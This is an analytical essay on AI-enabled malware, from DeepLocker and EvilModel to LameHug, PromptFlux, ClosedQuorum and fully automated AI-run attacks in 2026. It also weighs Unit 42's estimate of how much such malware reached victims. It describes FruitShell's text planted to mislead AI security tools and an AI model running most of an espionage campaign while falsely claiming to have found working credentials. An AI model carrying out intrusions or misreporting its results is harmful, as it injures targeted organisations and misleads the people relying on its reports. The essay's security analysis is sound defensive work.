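DeepLocker's neural network was small enough to travel inside a video-conferencing application. Most later AI-enabled malware relies on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Capable LLMs are far too big to hide in a malicious file, so the malware usually sends queries over the internet to a company that runs the model. Because such malware contains no model, it is hard to classify as either AI-aided or AI-embedded. It also needs an internet connection, access to an AI provider and written instructions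 for the model (prompts), which defenders can look for.

One piece of research, *EvilModel* (2021), was closer to DeepLocker. In it, Zhi Wang, Chaoge Liu and Xiang Cui hid malware among the numbers that make up a neural network. They fitted 36.9 megabytes of it into a 178-megabyte image-recognition network with less than 1% loss of accuracy, and the antivirus engines on VirusTotal did not detect it. But the network only hid the malware and played no part in determining when it should run or against whom.

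### Writing the malware

FunkSec, a ransomware family that emerged in late 2024, is a real example of malware probably written with AI. Several research teams concluded that part of its code came from an LLM. Unit 42, the research arm of the US security firm Palo Alto Networks, found seven versions compiled within six days in January 2025 and took that pace as a further sign of AI help (*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, 2026). The pace is weak evidence by itself, since a programmer can also write several small variations in a week without AI.

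FunkSec involved AI only during its development. The finished program behaves like other ransomware and deletes the backup copies that Windows keeps, one of the two warning signs G DATA described in 2018.

Attackers who use a commercial chatbot for this kind of work can expose themselves. An Iranian state-sponsored group asked Google's Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the group's campaign, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025).

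### Answering queries while the malware runs

Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LameHug in July 2025. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, had used it against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it sent prepared requests to an openly available Chinese model, received Windows commands in reply and ran them without checking them. The commands gathered information about the computer and copied the user's documents, which the program then sent to the attackers.

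Google had identified the same malware in June and called it PromptSteal. It was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen query an LLM in a live operation. The model contributed little, though, because APT28 could have written the commands itself and put them in the program, as malware authors have long done. A model may word the commands slightly differently each time, which would make a fixed signature less useful.

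In November 2025, Google listed LameHug among five families of malware with new AI features.

| Program | What it did | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| PromptSteal (LameHug) | Stole documents with commands obtained from an LLM | Used in real operations |
| QuietVault | Stole software developers' access tokens, then used AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for more secrets | Used in real operations |
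| FruitShell | Gave attackers remote control, and contained text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Used in real operations |
| PromptFlux | Requested new versions of its own code from Gemini | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Encrypted and stole files with scripts obtained from an LLM | Experimental |

FruitShell belongs on the list only loosely, because its AI feature is a defence against other people's AI. PromptLock was a prototype from New York University, not a criminal's work. The university's researchers uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and the security firm ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware before its origin became clear.

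PromptFlux was designed to change its own code, as the polymorphic viruses of the early 1990s did. In one version, Gemini was supposed to rewrite the whole program every hour. The author had switched off the self-rewriting function in some samples, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a computer. HonestCue, which Google first saw in September 2025, used Gemini to generate the code for its second stage, which downloads and starts another piece of malware. Google thought that one person or a small group was still testing HonestCue (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, February 2026).

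LameHug was nearly the reverse of DeepLocker, which carried a finished payload and hid both its purpose and its target. LameHug fetched part of its payload from outside, and its purpose was unusually easy to read because the attackers had described it to the model in plain English. Google's analysts learned from these prompts which information and documents the malware was meant to collect. An AI provider can also cut off such malware's access to its model, as Google did with PromptFlux, whereas nobody could have remotely disabled DeepLocker's neural network.

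### Choosing the next step

In 2023 the security firm HYAS presented EyeSpy, an experimental program that used AI to examine a computer, pick out the applications most likely to hold sensitive data and choose a method of attack. Real attackers later built similar programs. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* explains that PromptSpy, an Android backdoor Google described in May 2026, uses Gemini to interpret the phone's screen and decide what to do. Like DeepLocker, PromptSpy relies on AI to interpret its surroundings, but it does so to operate a phone it has already infected, whereas DeepLocker's network determined whether to attack.

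In September 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, described ClosedQuorum, a Windows program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets (Fetterman, 2026, *The Closed Quorum*). Once installed, it sends the same question to four commercial AI models: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. Each model picks an action from a fixed menu, which includes stealing data and making sure the malware survives a restart. The program then carries out the action with the most votes. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) adds that the program settles ties by a fixed order of preference, with DeepSeek first.

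Ordinary malware usually takes orders from a control server, which defenders can block if they find its address. ClosedQuorum needs neither a control server nor a person to give orders, but it must still connect to the AI companies, and an analyst can read the menu. Cisco Talos found the program by using a toolkit that searches information about collected files, so the discovery doesn't show that ClosedQuorum ever infected anyone. A month later, Talos reported NIK C2, a system with built-in AI for controlling infected computers, which it had observed in the wild.

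### Running the whole operation

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign run largely by its own model. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude sometimes claimed, wrongly, to have found working login details. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100. It said the danger came less from the individual techniques than from the software around the model, which let Claude carry out one stage of the attack after another.

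In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat from state-backed hackers, but by November it was describing a critical inflection point. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google believed Russian-speaking hackers had carried out the first attack run by AI from start to finish. Their system watched for security fixes in widely used software, worked out which flaw each fix repaired, then wrote an attack and launched it with no person involved. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

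Other investigations from the second half of 2026 also found that AI made attacks faster. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an intruder whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into a company's network within hours. According to ITPro, Google found a criminal who had used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign in less than six hours. The campaign collected thousands of login credentials.

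*AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) reports custom malware and stolen credentials on government systems. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (Unit 42, 2026) describes attackers who used Cairn, a freely available framework for AI agents.

These attacks are far more ambitious than DeepLocker, but much less stealthy. Otto reports that Google's analysts found the automated tools gave up stealth for speed and left plenty of evidence. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise describe agents that used standard hacking tools and left recognisable traces. Because the model runs outside the victim's network, investigators may recover the tools but not the AI that directed them.

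### How much AI-enabled malware reached victims

In an August 2026 study, Unit 42 tried to measure how much of this malware had spread beyond laboratories. It collected 405 files from its own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. It included any malware that contained AI, spread with the help of AI or merely exploited an AI brand. Some files were ordinary programs that secretly mined cryptocurrency and had "ChatGPT" in their names.

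The researchers then searched the records of computers running the firm's protection software and found 12 of the 405 files, or 3%. A separate search of files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent in for analysis found roughly 15 to 20. Unit 42 concluded that about 97% of the samples existed only in sandboxes and public repositories.

Demonstrations were the largest group among the samples that never reached a customer. Some would attack only the tester's own machine, and some ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could recover the money. Others came from companies testing whether their defences would catch AI malware they had read about. The rest were conventional malware disguised as AI products.

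Even the 12 files that reached customers contained little AI. Eight were versions of FunkSec according to the study's sample list, although its text gives the number as seven. The most widespread was a fake recipe application found at more than 50 organisations. Another file was included only because it arrived with bait that used AI brand names. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as querying a model while running.

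Palo Alto Networks' software raised an alert for all 12, using the same methods that catch other malware. SecurityWeek summarized the result in the title *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. But Palo Alto Networks sells the software and sees only its own customers, who may be better defended than most. The sample also contained only files that had already been identified as malware, so it excluded any that nobody had detected.

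A bigger problem is that the records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, ending before CERT-UA reported LameHug. The study is therefore good evidence that AI-enabled malware was rare among these customers in early 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about August 2026, the month in its title.

Two days after the study, Unit 42 warned that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). The warning is compatible with the study because it was about AI agents that carry out attacks, and an agent can break into a network with ordinary tools that would not count as AI-enabled malware.

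The same distinction applies to a much larger figure from autumn 2026, in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. An attack can be linked to AI even if the malware contains none. For example, a gang might write its phishing emails with a chatbot and then install ordinary ransomware. All 84% could in principle be attacks of this kind. Unit 42's 3% is the share of known AI-related files that turned up on customers' computers, not the share of attacks that involve AI, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

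### A sceptic at IBM

Some of IBM's own specialists played down the threat. Ruben Boonen leads the development of hacking tools for an IBM team that tests clients' networks by attacking them with permission. In an article by IBM staff writer Kosinski, evidently from 2024 because it refers to August 2023 as "last summer", Boonen said there was no need to worry much about AI-powered malware yet. He had seen no demonstration in which AI enabled "something that was not possible without it", and he doubted that experiments such as EyeSpy would succeed against his clients.

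Boonen was talking mainly about LLMs. Taken literally, his remark does not account for DeepLocker, which his employer, IBM, demonstrated in 2018, because deriving a key from a live face requires something like a neural network.

The article's statement that IBM's researchers had found no evidence of attackers using AI to generate new malware in the wild was soon out of date. FunkSec emerged in late 2024, and LameHug followed in the summer of 2025. But a competent programmer could have done everything they did by hand, and Unit 42's results fit the view of Boonen's colleague Ben Shipley that malware written by AI "is still going to behave like malware."

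The attacks of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Boonen's advice. People can also study a security fix and write an attack from it, but AI can do so unattended, around the clock, for one program after another. Boonen had expected that if models kept improving, they would at some point be able to do "substantial things" and people would have to take the threat more seriously. By November 2026 that point had come for AI-run attacks, though there was still little evidence for malware with AI inside it.

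### Looking for another DeepLocker

None of the malware described above uses a neural network to recognise a chosen victim. This includes Google's five families of November 2025, the 12 files on Unit 42's customers' computers and ClosedQuorum in September 2026. Unit 42 found no pattern in who received the 12 files, which suggests that the attackers spread them widely instead of aiming at particular organisations. This section covers only prominent cases, so somebody may have used a program like DeepLocker that does not appear here.

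Even a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence that no such malware exists, partly because of how researchers search. Fetterman (2026) released Talos's toolkit to the public in *Introducing CAIRN*. The toolkit, which is unrelated to the attackers' framework of the same name, looks for signs of LLMs, such as embedded prompts and the internet addresses of AI providers. A face-recognition network that runs entirely on the victim's computer needs neither. Unit 42 began with files already linked to AI, which would not have included a locked program that passed for a normal video-conferencing tool.

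The more likely analysts are to notice such malware, the more their failure to find any suggests that attackers aren't using it. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers are using it. If analysts had a 10% chance of noticing it, finding none should lower that estimate to 47%. If they had a 90% chance, the estimate should fall to 9%. Nobody knows the real chance of detection, but IBM argued that it would be low.

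The chance of discovery would depend on the kind of attack. An attacker who spread the carrier application to millions of people would give analysts many opportunities to examine it, and Kaspersky found Gauss even though it could not unlock the payload. Years of searching without finding such malware would therefore be fairly good evidence against widespread use, but much weaker evidence that no government had used it once, against one person, and then deleted it.
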